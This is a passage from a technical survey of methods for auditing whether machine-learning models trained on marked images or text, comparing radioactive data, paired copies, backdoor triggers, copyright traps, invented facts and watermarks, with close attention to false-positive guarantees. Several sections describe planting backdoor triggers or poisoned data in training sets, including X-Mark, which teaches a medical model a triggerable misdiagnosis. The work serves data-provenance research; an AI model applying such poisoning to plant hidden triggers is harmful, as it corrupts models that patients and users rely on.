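|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 | below −150 |
| DenseNet-121 | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 | below −150 |
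| VGG-16 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 | −106.6 |
| Copy trained on the outputs of a marked ResNet-18 | −1.6 | −3.1 | −13.6 | −34.2 | −137.4 |

Marking 1% of ImageNet means marking about 13 images per class. This was enough to give very strong evidence that two of the networks had been trained on marked images, but the evidence for VGG-16 was weaker (*p* = 0.007). Two public models that had not been trained on marked images gave *p*-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither of which is significant.

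The owner can run the test without the suspect's weights by querying the model many times, training a copy to imitate its full list of probabilities, and testing the copy (last row of the table). A more direct black-box test checks whether the suspect's loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones, but it worked only when at least 20% of the training data carried marks.

The scheme also requires the owner to know how the trainer will sort the images into classes. An owner of a personal photo collection doesn't know this, and can't rely on using one direction for all the images. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) tried a single direction for all classes and detected almost none of the models trained on the marked data.

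### Two copies and a coin flip

Huang and colleagues instead propose a scheme that doesn't depend on labels. The owner makes two versions of each image, *x* + δ and *x* − δ, then flips a coin to decide which one to publish and keeps the other private. For each image, the owner chooses the pattern δ to make the two versions as different as possible to a public feature extractor, while changing no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255.

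Later the owner applies an ordinary membership test to both versions of each image. For classifiers, Huang and colleagues randomly alter each version 16 times, average the model's outputs and measure the confidence of the average. If the model never trained on the published images, either version in a pair is equally likely to score higher. If it did, the published version should score higher in more than half of the pairs. The membership test can be weak on individual pairs because the evidence comes from the count across all of them.

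Testing 5,000 pairs this way would take 160,000 queries. To use fewer, the owner tests the pairs in random order and stops once the evidence is strong enough. But an owner who runs an ordinary 5% test after every pair and stops at the first positive result will accuse innocent trainers much more than 5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues solve this with a sequence of confidence intervals that are valid simultaneously. Let *N′* be the number of pairs, out of all *N*, in which the published version would score higher. The owner starts with a prior distribution $\pi_0(n)$ over the possible values of *N′* and updates it to $\pi_t(n)$ after *t* pairs. The interval at that point covers the values of *n* for which

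$$\frac{\pi_0(n)}{\pi_t(n)} < \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At the true value of *N′*, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never changes, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The owner can therefore check the interval after every pair, and the probability that any of the intervals misses *N′* is still at most α. Huang (2026) calls such guarantees anytime-valid in *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*.

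The owner concludes that the model used the data when the lower end of an interval reaches a threshold *T*. For an innocent model, this can happen only if an interval is wrong or if the coin flips happened to favour the published versions in at least *T* pairs. The second probability satisfies

$$\Pr[N' \ge T] \le \left(\frac{e^{\,2T/N-1}}{(2T/N)^{2T/N}}\right)^{N/2}$$

If *T* is large enough to keep the right-hand side at or below *p* − α, the total false positive rate is below *p*. Huang and colleagues set *p* to 0.05 and α to 0.025. For 5,000 pairs, *T* is then 2,638, or 52.8% of the pairs. An exact binomial calculation would give a *T* of 2,570, so the bound is somewhat conservative.

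On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the test typically needed about 95 pairs when the model returned probabilities and the owner knew the labels. It needed about 300 when neither was true. On CIFAR-10, where models memorise less, it needed between 1,100 and 2,300 pairs. At a commercial price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, the most expensive of these audits would cost a little over $100.

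The next table shows how many of 20 trained models each method detected. The test for paired copies used only the predicted labels, while the test for radioactive data used the weights and the correct classes.

| Method and dataset | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired copies, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Radioactive data, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Paired copies, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
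| Radioactive data, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 14 | 20 | 20 |

Radioactive data does much worse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, probably in part because it produces one cosine per class. That leaves only ten observations to pool on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 on ImageNet. Paired copies produce one observation per image.

Several owners can also use paired copies to audit the same model. When ten owners each contributed a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, all 200 audits with paired copies succeeded, compared with 90 of 200 with radioactive data. The paired test gave no false positives in 20 runs on models not trained on the published images. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate above 10%, so the assurance that false positives are rare comes from the proof.

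To convince a third party, Huang and colleagues have the owner commit to both versions of every image before publishing. They also derive the random order of testing from a hash of the commitments, so the owner can't search for a favourable order. As with canaries, the commitment doesn't prove that the owner chose at random which version of each image to publish, so the owner should use a public draw to choose.

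One pair cannot give a *p*-value below 0.5, so an owner testing a single photograph needs at least 20 equally likely versions to reach 0.05. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025) extends the researchers' earlier approach to individual images, again with a tunable false positive rate. Huang, Gong and Reiter used it to check two methods of approximate unlearning, which try to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the whole model. Neither method removed the images' influence from classifiers or from CLIP models, which match images to captions, even when unlearning reduced the models' usefulness by 10.33%.

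### Making a few images memorable

An individual's photographs may make up far less than 1% of a training set. With so few images, each one needs a stronger mark, which may have to be visible.

Wenger and colleagues call their marked images isotopes. The user blends an unusual pattern into some of their photographs, and the trainer unknowingly gives most of the marked photographs the same label, such as the user's name in a face-recognition system. The model learns to associate the pattern with that label. To test a model, the user adds the pattern to pictures of other people and measures whether the probability of the label rises. The rise is usually too small to change the model's answer, so the user compares many pictures with and without the pattern.

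Wenger and colleagues report 97% detection accuracy on ImageNet and 89% on Google's Vertex AI, a commercial training service. They could distinguish up to 215 isotopes in one face-recognition dataset. Physical objects in the photographs also worked as marks, with up to 95% accuracy.

Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, dispute the low false positive rate behind these results. They found that Wenger and colleagues had used one procedure to test patterns the model had seen and another to test patterns it had not. When Chen and Pattabiraman used the same procedure for both, the false positive rate rose from 0% to more than 30%.

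Their own tool, MembershipTracker, checks the marked photographs directly. Each user draws a pattern of 16 coloured stripes from 11 colours, which allows about $4.6\times10^{16}$ patterns. The user blends it into each photograph as

$$x_{\text{marked}} = 0.7\,x + 0.3\,x_{\text{stripes}}$$

and adds a faint computer-generated texture that changes each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The stripes make the image an outlier, and the texture disrupts its ordinary features, so the model has to rely more on the stripes to fit the label. The user doesn't need to train anything.

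In a CIFAR-100 experiment where each user contributed 25 of the 25,000 training images, Chen and Pattabiraman measured the effect of each step on the TPR at an FPR of 1%:

| What the user does | TPR |
|---|---|
| Leaves the images unmarked | 1.28% |
| Blends in stripes | 16.44% |
| Blends in stripes and adds texture | 57.8% |
| Does both, and averages the loss over all 25 images | 100% |

Averaging helps because a model that wasn't trained on the user's images may have a low loss on a few of them, but is unlikely to have a low loss on nearly all of them. At an FPR of 0%, MembershipTracker had a TPR of 100% on five datasets and six network architectures. It also worked on ImageNet. Users marked between 0.005% and 0.1% of the training data, and model accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When 500 users marked their images at once, half of the training set was marked. The tool still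 identified all of the users, but accuracy fell by 8.9 points. The conference that published the work awarded it a badge for reproduced results.

The measured FPR of 0% does not guarantee that the true rate is zero. Chen and Pattabiraman simulated 5,000 users whose images the model had not seen, gave each user random stripes, and set the threshold below the users' lowest average loss. Even if these users had been independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. They were not independent, because the simulation drew their images repeatedly from the same limited pool. A real user would also have to find comparable images that the suspect model hadn't trained on, which is the same difficulty as in ordinary membership inference.

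Chen and Pattabiraman also tried paired copies with about as few images as their own method uses, and found that performance fell considerably. The faint marks probably don't change the model's behaviour enough. A statistical test could still succeed with this few images, since 18 favourable pairs out of 25 would give *p* = 0.02.

### Backdoor marks and the t-test

Backdoors, which some trainers use to mark their models, can also mark a dataset. The data owner adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the images. Early versions required mislabelled images, which a trainer can find and remove. "Clean-label" versions leave every label correct. Li and colleagues developed one, UBW-C, in 2022, and later designs have adopted their verification method.

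Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, apply the idea to CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The owner picks a condition and marks some of the X-rays that really show it. A neural network generates a different faint pattern for each X-ray, concentrated in the regions that matter most for the diagnosis. It trains against a stand-in classifier with two goals:

- On X-rays that show the condition, the pattern should hide the signs of it from the classifier. A model that later trains on these images then has to use the pattern itself to predict the label.
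- On X-rays that don't show the condition, the pattern should make the classifier report it.

A further penalty discourages fine detail, because trainers usually shrink X-rays before using them. The resulting models classified 100% of marked X-rays from patients without the condition as showing it, and lost no accuracy on ordinary X-rays. But the method teaches a medical model to make a specific mistake, which anyone who obtains the pattern generator could trigger.

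For verification, the owner takes X-rays that don't show the condition and compares the model's probability for the condition before and after marking. If $P_b$ is the probability for the original and $P_v$ for the marked version, a one-sided paired t-test compares

$$H_0: P_v = P_b + \tau \qquad \text{with} \qquad H_1: P_v > P_b + \tau$$

where τ is a margin that the verifier chooses. For a model trained on the marked dataset, the average shift was 0.84 and the *p*-value was $10^{-53}$.

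The randomness in a t-test comes from the choice of test images, so this *p*-value shows only that this particular model's average shift is almost certainly larger than τ. It doesn't show what caused the shift or how often innocent models shift that much, so it doesn't mean that an innocent model has a one in $10^{53}$ chance of failing the test. With enough test images, any true shift above τ will give a tiny *p*-value. For radioactive data and paired copies, the randomness comes from a draw the owner made before publication, so the *p*-value does limit the chance of accusing an innocent trainer.

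The problem appears in Kulkarni and colleagues' own control, Ind-M, which apparently tests an innocent model with the genuine marks. The probability still rose by 0.26 on average, which is unsurprising because the pattern generator was trained to fool an innocent classifier. The *p*-value was 0.41, so the test correctly led to no accusation. An earlier method gave a shift of 0.29 and a *p*-value of 0.058 there. These figures fit a margin of about 0.25. With a margin of 0.20 and the same spread in the data, the *p*-value for X-Mark would have been about 0.02, and the test would have led to a false accusation.

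Lowering the margin also strongly affects detection. When Huang and colleagues ran UBW-C on CIFAR-100 models with 1% of the data marked, it detected none of 20 models at a margin of 0.25 and 19 of 20 at 0.20. The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of margin, which the t-test does not justify.

Sablayrolles and colleagues found another source of false positives when they blended a random noise pattern into one class of ImageNet. The model became more confident about that class in about 90% of images with the pattern, but any other random noise had the same effect. Comparing the true pattern with many others drawn the same way would have exposed this. The comparison would also turn a backdoor test into a rank test, if the owner had drawn the true pattern at random from the same set.

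### Models that learn without labels

Many image models now learn without class labels. In contrastive learning, a network called an encoder learns to give similar features to two altered views of the same image and different features to other images. Other developers then build classifiers on top of the encoder. A mark that works by predicting a label fails in this kind of training because there are no labels to predict.

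Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six backdoor methods for contrastive learning and found that they often failed as attacks. The triggers frequently did not produce the intended wrong answer, and some methods worked only on certain datasets or required knowing how the encoder would later be used. But images with the same trigger still ended up close together in feature space, whatever they showed. Dai and colleagues used this clustering as the signal and found that four of the six methods could mark datasets. The dataset's owner can look for the clustering in the encoder's features, or in the probabilities or labels from a classifier built on the encoder.

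Paired copies can be marked the same way for encoders, with only the membership test changed. Huang and colleagues marked 10% of the training images and detected their use in 19 of 20 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and all 20 trained on CIFAR-100. Detection was less reliable when the encoder trained for fewer passes over the data.

The owner of an art collection can prompt a text-to-image service and look at the results, but usually can't submit an image and get back a loss or a probability. The mark therefore has to appear in the pictures the service generates.

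Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, put the mark in an image's low frequencies, meaning the broad variations in brightness and colour across the picture, as opposed to edges and fine texture. The owner picks one secret image and mixes a little of its low-frequency content into every picture in the collection. If *X* and *V* are the Fourier transforms of the original and the secret image, the marked version has the transform

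$$\hat{X} = X + \alpha M (V - X), \qquad M = e^{-r^2/2c^2}$$

Here *r* is the distance from the lowest frequency, *c* = 0.20 controls how quickly the mask *M* fades, and α = 0.02. At the lowest frequency the result is 98% original and 2% secret image, and the secret image's share shrinks as the frequency rises. Marking takes 0.39 seconds per image on an ordinary processor and leaves the captions unchanged.

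The owner then trains a small classifier to distinguish marked images from the originals and applies it to the generator's output. Ho and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the Stable Diffusion generator on marked Pokémon pictures. In some tests the trainer first augmented the pictures, rewrote the captions or redrew every picture with another generator. Across eight settings, the classifier identified an average of 91.1% of generated pictures at an FPR of 1%, compared with 73.2% for the next best method. The worst result was 65.9%, for the newer version with augmentation. With 30 generated pictures per model, accuracy in deciding whether a model had trained on marked data averaged 94.8%, but was only 58.5% in that setting. Marks placed at middle and high frequencies appeared less reliably in the generated pictures.

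These results come from fine-tuning on collections in which every image carried the mark. They don't show whether a small marked collection would leave a detectable trace in a generator trained on billions of images.

The guarantee is also weaker than for paired copies. The owner uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the suspect's scores tend to be higher than those from clean models. In the experiments, the clean models trained on unmarked versions of the same pictures. A real owner would have to use other models, whose pictures may score differently because of their style or colouring, and generating more pictures would only make that difference more statistically significant.

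### What the owner gives up

The schemes differ in how much access they need, how much of the training data must carry marks and how much the marks alter the images.

| Scheme | Access to the model | Share of training data marked | Protection against false accusation | Cost to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Weights, or full probabilities to train a copy | 1% to 20% | Exact *p*-value from a random direction | Invisible change; owner must know the classes |
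| Paired copies | Labels are enough | 1% to 10% | Proven bound from coin flips | Up to 10 levels per pixel; second version stays private |
| Isotopes | Probabilities | Part of one user's images | Hypothesis test; disputed error rate | Visible blended pattern |
| MembershipTracker | Probabilities | 0.005% to 0.1% | Threshold measured on simulated users | Visible stripes and faint texture |
| X-Mark | Probabilities | Part of one class | t-test with a chosen margin | Up to 16 levels per pixel; trained model misreads marked images |
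| SpectralCanary | Generated images | All of the fine-tuning set | Comparison with clean models | Nearly invisible change |

All of these results assume a trainer who doesn't know about the marks or makes limited efforts to remove them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys protective changes to images more broadly and finds that most evaluations involve only opponents who adapt to the protection weakly or not at all.

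An owner could probably combine the advantages of MembershipTracker, which needs the fewest images, and paired copies, which have the best guarantee for a black-box test. MembershipTracker's stripes are already drawn at random from a huge set, so a verifier could apply the rank test by blending other random stripe patterns into the same photographs and comparing the average losses. The result then wouldn't depend on whether the owner's photographs were unusually easy to classify. The owner would only have to keep the unmarked originals and register the pattern before publishing.

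## Marking text before it is released

The owner of a photograph can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but small changes to text are easier to see. Changing one letter of a word changes the tokens a language model receives, and a reader may take it for a typo. Researchers have tried three main ways to mark text despite this. The owner can add a random string to each document, have a language model rewrite the text with a hidden bias in its choice of words, or edit the text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often.

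The value of the evidence for a mark depends on the stage of training. Pretraining uses a huge, general collection of text, while fine-tuning uses much smaller sets. An archive of 10 million tokens might make up an entire fine-tuning set but only a millionth of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus. The smallest *p*-values for marked text come from fine-tuning.

### Random strings and lookalike letters

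Wei, Wang and Jia propose the simplest mark in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024). The owner draws one random character string and appends it to every document in a collection before publishing. A verifier later computes the suspect model's average loss on that string and on many new strings drawn the same way, then ranks the owner's string among them, as in the rank test described earlier. Computing the loss requires the model's token probabilities.

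They measure the strength of a mark with a Z-score:

$$Z = \frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *T* is the loss on the true string, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the new strings. If those losses follow a normal distribution, a Z-score of −2 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02. Comparing the true string with 999 new strings can't give a *p*-value below 0.001, so any smaller *p*-value depends on the normal distribution being a good fit.

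Training on more copies of the mark strengthens it by lowering *T*, while lengthening the string strengthens it by lowering σ, because the loss is then averaged over more characters. Suppose the loss on a single random character has a standard deviation of 1.5, and training lowers the average loss on the mark by 1. With 20 characters, σ is about 0.34 and Z is about −3. With 80 characters, σ is about 0.17 and Z is about −6. In the experiments, longer strings kept helping, but marking more than about 200 documents added little because the loss on the string can't fall below zero.

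These pretraining experiments were small, with models of 70 to 410 million parameters and up to 12 billion tokens. When an 80-character string appeared in 256 documents, more training data weakened the mark in the smallest model but barely affected it in the largest.

Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM-176B, using natural identifiers, as Rossi and colleagues later did. BLOOM's pretraining data consists of 341 billion tokens of mostly public text, including StackExchange posts that contain many file hashes of 32, 64 or 128 hexadecimal digits. The team compared the model's loss on common hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length. They estimate that detection is reliable, at a Z-score of −2, once a hash occurs about 90 times. Some 128-digit hashes occurred as few as 12 times and still had Z-scores below −10. Two other hashes gave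 weak signals despite occurring many times, because nearly all of their occurrences were in a single document.

A newspaper could easily put 90 copies of a string in its archive. But the BLOOM result is observational, since nobody chose at random which hashes would occur often. The search tool also counted occurrences rather than documents. Newer models often train on trillions of tokens, so the same 90 copies would make up a much smaller share of their training data.

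Because a random string is easy to spot, Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with characters that look the same, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". A secret seed determines which of 28 possible replacements to make, separately for each word in the vocabulary. The text looks normal to readers, but the model receives rare tokens in place of common ones. This mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

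However, lookalike marks from different owners weaken one another. Many words have only a few possible disguised spellings, so if enough owners use the method, the model is trained on most of them, and the spellings a given owner didn't use are no longer unfamiliar to it. Random strings don't have this problem because there are far more of them.

### Copyright traps and invented facts

Mapmakers have traditionally added fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to books. They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, to insert traps into books in its training data. Most of the traps were passages generated by another language model. Each trap appeared in only one book, where it was repeated up to 1,000 times, and training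 went through the books twice.

To test a trap, Meeus and colleagues divided CroissantLLM's loss on it by the loss of a model that had not trained on it. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing inserted traps from unused ones generated in the same way.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
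| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

On books without traps, two existing membership tests had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, so the longest and most repeated traps, with an AUC of 0.748, were a clear improvement. They are still weak evidence for a single book, because an unused trap outranks a true one about a quarter of the time, which would make the average *p*-value about 0.25. A publisher could pool the evidence from many books. If the scores are roughly normal, 18 books with independent traps would give about an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.001.

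A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, which is more than the average length of the books in the experiment. Adding this much text is impractical for a novelist, but an online publisher can hide traps in the code of a web page, where readers won't see them. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler collected a trap hidden there. Traps with more surprising wording were easier to detect, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the most surprising and 0.65 for the least.

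Several differences may explain why 90 copies of a hash were enough in BLOOM while 100 copies of a trap left little trace in CroissantLLM. BLOOM has 135 times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as many tokens. Its hashes were also mostly spread over many documents, while all the copies of a trap were in one book.

It seems that traps can allow a hypothesis test, although Wei and colleagues argue that they don't because they involve no random draw. Meeus and colleagues generated their traps by random sampling, so an owner who records the exact procedure could generate alternatives later and rank the true trap among them.

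Exact repetition makes a trap easy to remove as duplicate text, so later designs avoid it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another. According to the paper, these traps probably make a text harder to read unless the publisher hides them, and a determined trainer could still remove them.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, repeat an invented fact instead of a fixed passage. Their main example is "Heritage Pie", a dish from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They pick the country and ingredients at random from lists of plausible options, then have a language model write many different documents about the dish. To test whether a model was trained on these documents, they compare its loss on the original description with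 its loss on 1,000 versions that name other countries and ingredients.

They pretrained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch on 100 million tokens. Adding 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the training data, was enough for the mark to reach a *p*-value of 0.05 at every document length they tried. Facts with more randomly chosen details gave stronger signals. The mark also worked in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but it weakened as they added more training data.

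A verifier can test for an invented fact by asking the model about it, which works even if a service returns only text. If the owner drew each of four details from ten equally likely options, a model that had never seen the documents would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting all four right. But the owner has to publish something false, and a plausible fact, like Harry Potter's name, can spread to pages the owner didn't write.

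### Green and red lists

AI companies can watermark their models' output, meaning that they add a secret statistical bias to its choice of words, so that they can recognise the text later. In a common design, a program hashes a secret key together with the last few tokens before the model writes each new one. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability *g*, they now have

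$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

With δ = 3, a 25% chance of picking a green token rises to 87%. But if the model assigns 99.9% probability to a red token, the chance of picking a green one rises only from 0.1% to 2%. The bias therefore mainly affects text where several words would fit, and has little effect on names and fixed phrases.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If each green list contains half of the vocabulary, 100 tokens of unmarked text should include about 50 green ones. The probability that they include 65 or more is about 0.002, as in the earlier example with 100 pairs of articles.

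An owner can mark existing text by having a language model rewrite it with the watermark switched on. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, found that this works well on books and Wikipedia articles but poorly on code, where many changes would break the program. They also found that common phrases can make the *p*-values for a key too high or too low, even on unmarked text. They therefore tried 50 keys for each setting and kept the one whose *p*-values were closest to uniform.

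Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb Your Data*, instead choose among paraphrases written by a language model. A second model scores how likely each paraphrase is, and they keep one that scores about the same as the original. They later compare the suspect model's token probabilities with the scoring model's. They report detecting marked text that made up less than 0.001% of the training corpus, with *p*-values for used and unused data over nine orders of magnitude apart. This gap doesn't by itself limit false accusations.

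### How a model inherits the bias

A model that trains on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity, a term they borrow from Sablayrolles and colleagues' work on marked images. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, then fine-tuned another model of the same size on mixtures of marked and unmarked text.

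The inherited bias is much weaker than the original, so the verifier has to count many more tokens. Suppose 51% of a model's tokens are green, where chance would give 50%. In a sample of 100 tokens, a model that was not trained on the marked text would produce at least 51% green tokens 46% of the time. In a sample of 225,000 tokens, the probability that it would do so is about $10^{-21}$.

The most sensitive way to count is what Sander and colleagues call reading mode. The verifier passes the watermarked text through the suspect model, records the model's top prediction for the token at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are on the green list for the preceding words. This tests the model in the contexts where it may have learned the bias. If a service returns only generated text, the verifier has to prompt it and score the answers, counting only tokens that follow word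 sequences found in marked text.

The table shows how small a marked share they could detect.

| What the verifier has | Next-token predictions | Generated text only |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text itself | *p* < $10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | *p* < $10^{-10}$ with 1% marked |
| Other text with the same watermark | *p* < $10^{-5}$ with 5% marked | *p* < $10^{-5}$ with 10% marked |

The second row describes a chatbot company that doesn't know which of its answers a competitor collected. A publisher would normally be in the first row, because it knows what it released.

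These *p*-values are valid only if the verifier leaves out tokens that the model may have copied from its prompt. If the prompt already contains a word sequence followed by a green token, even an innocent model may copy that token. When Sander and colleagues counted such cases in generated text, models that had never trained on marked text got an average *p*-value below $10^{-30}$. Once they excluded sequences that were repeated or already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

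Detection is also weaker when the hash uses more preceding tokens. In one test on generated text, hashing one token gave an average *p*-value of about $10^{-44}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for two tokens and 0.04 for four. Shorter sequences recur more often in the training data, so the model has more opportunities to learn each list.

*TextSeal* (2026) reports that three newer watermarks also pass from one model to another trained on its answers, without significantly affecting the second model's math performance. As in Sander and colleagues' work, a model wrote the watermarked text from scratch rather than rewriting a publisher's text.

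### Reading the bias from generated text: TRACE

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for services that return only text. TRACE rewrites a dataset using SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. At each step the rewriting model draws several candidate tokens, and the watermark's key determines which one wins a series of random knockout rounds. Each token's probability stays the same when averaged over all possible keys, so the watermark does not systematically favour any word.

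The verifier tests a model by prompting it with questions from the dataset and using the key to score the words in its answers. TRACE counts only the tokens that a separate language model is most uncertain about, because a model learns little of the bias where one word is the obvious choice.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on each of four marked datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the *p*-value was below $10^{-8}$, and in one of those it was about $10^{-172}$. The other two had *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.05. The entire dataset was marked in these tests. When only half of a medical dataset was marked, the *p*-value was still below $10^{-30}$.

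Such tiny values depend on the assumption that an innocent model's tokens score exactly 0.5 on average. TRACE's control experiment casts doubt on this. None of the 12 tests on innocent models was significant, but five gave a *p*-value of 1.00 to two decimals, which should happen in about one test in 200. In those cases, something about the key, the text or the model made green-like tokens rarer than expected by chance. This error favours the trainer, but with a different key it might favour the accuser, and it could not be detected from the formula.

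### Comparing the true key with other keys

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, found the same kind of error when they tried to reproduce earlier work on green lists. Even after they carefully removed repeated sequences, some combinations of key, text and model gave misleading *p*-values. Their solution, published in July 2026, is to apply the rank test to the keys. The verifier scores the suspect model with a million keys, the true one and random others, and the *p*-value is the rank of the true key divided by a million. This removes the assumption that tokens are independent.

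The test assumes that only training favours the true key. This isn't guaranteed, because the verifier tests the model on text written with that key. If the rewriting model plans several words ahead, it may choose phrases whose most obvious next word is green, and a model that wasn't trained on the text would predict that word too. The problem seems to have been small in these experiments, since the pooled *p*-values for clean models were close to uniform.

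A harder problem is that the choice of key can skew the score. In some experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one of the two keys scored consistently higher than the other, even on models that had seen no marked text. They call such keys "warm". The difference largely disappeared when they trained models from scratch, which suggests that it came from an interaction between the key and the existing model.

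At a threshold of 0.01, the rank test gives an owner at most a 1% chance of drawing a key that would flag a given innocent model. But such a key may also flag other innocent products built on the same base model, and the test doesn't limit how often this happens once the key is drawn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest screening keys on representative models and data before using them. The million comparison keys would then have to pass the same screening, or the true key's rank would no longer give a valid *p*-value.

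They also compared the watermark with ordinary loss-based tests, using Qwen3-1.7B and 1,500 documents about fictional events. For each model trained on rewritten documents, they trained a matching model on the originals. The table shows the AUC for deciding whether a fine-tuned model had trained on a particular set when they divided the collection into 16 sets, each with its own key.

| Passes over the documents | Watermark | Loss |
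|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap was wider in training runs of 10 billion tokens. Loss-based tests were nearly perfect throughout, while the watermark was undetectable after one pass over the marked text. It gave a clear signal only in models pretrained from scratch with 8 or 16 passes. Even with 16 passes, marked text made up less than 0.08% of the training tokens.

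Loss therefore carries more information about membership, but the experiment used unseen documents and clean models, which an outsider usually lacks. The watermark test gives a *p*-value without them, but it still needs the suspect model's prediction at every position in the text. Collecting these predictions from a commercial service would be expensive, even if the service allowed it.

### Random pairs of words

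In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) combine a rank-style guarantee with a test that needs only generated text. They take about 450 fairly common words from a dataset. These form about 100,000 possible pairs, and they draw 250 of them at random as the secret key. A language model then edits the dataset in three rounds. When a passage contains one word of a secret pair, the model adds the other if it fits the meaning, and otherwise tries to remove the first.

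For example, one question asked which activity would help protect the natural habitats of animals. The edited version replaces "activity" with "action by people on the planet" and "animals" with "wildlife".

To test a model, the verifier asks it 20,000 times to write a question. For every possible pair, the verifier calculates how strongly the presence of one word in an answer correlates with the presence of the other, and subtracts the same correlation in the original dataset. The test counts how many secret pairs exceed a fixed threshold. If *K* of all *N* pairs exceed it, and the key contains *d* pairs, the number of secret pairs *X* above the threshold in an innocent model follows the hypergeometric distribution:

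$$\Pr[X = x] = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{d-x}}{\binom{N}{d}}$$

This is the distribution for drawing *d* balls without replacement from an urn in which *K* of the *N* balls are red. If 5% of all pairs exceed the threshold, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs would exceed it by chance, and the probability that 25 or more would do so is about 0.0009. As in the rank test, the only randomness is the owner's draw, so the answers and the pairs don't have to be independent of one another.

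Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 benchmark questions, using five keys for each combination of model and question set. The median *p*-value was below 0.01 in all 12 combinations, and 58 of the 60 runs were significant at 0.05. They also tested TRACE on the same datasets, and it detected 36 of 60. TRACE's much smaller *p*-values in its original experiments came from different datasets and settings, so neither comparison shows which method is better in general.

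They also mixed one of the marked datasets with unmarked paper abstracts. The table shows the median *p*-values.

| Model | All marked | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

Three of the four models had a median *p*-value below 0.01 when marked data made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens. For the two larger models, the median was still below 0.05 when the share was 0.7%. Nobody has tested the method in pretraining, where the share would usually be far smaller.

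### Damage to the text

The evidence for each kind of mark comes from different conditions, which matter as much as the *p*-values when choosing between them.

| Mark | Training stage and model size | Access needed | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Pretraining, 70–410 million parameters; existing hashes in a 176-billion-parameter model | Token probabilities | One added string per document |
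| Lookalike letters | Pretraining, small models | Token probabilities | Looks the same, but the tokens differ |
| Copyright traps | Pretraining, 1.3 billion | Token probabilities | Up to 1,000 added passages per book |
| Invented facts | Pretraining, 160 million to 1 billion | Token probabilities, or answers to questions | False statements |
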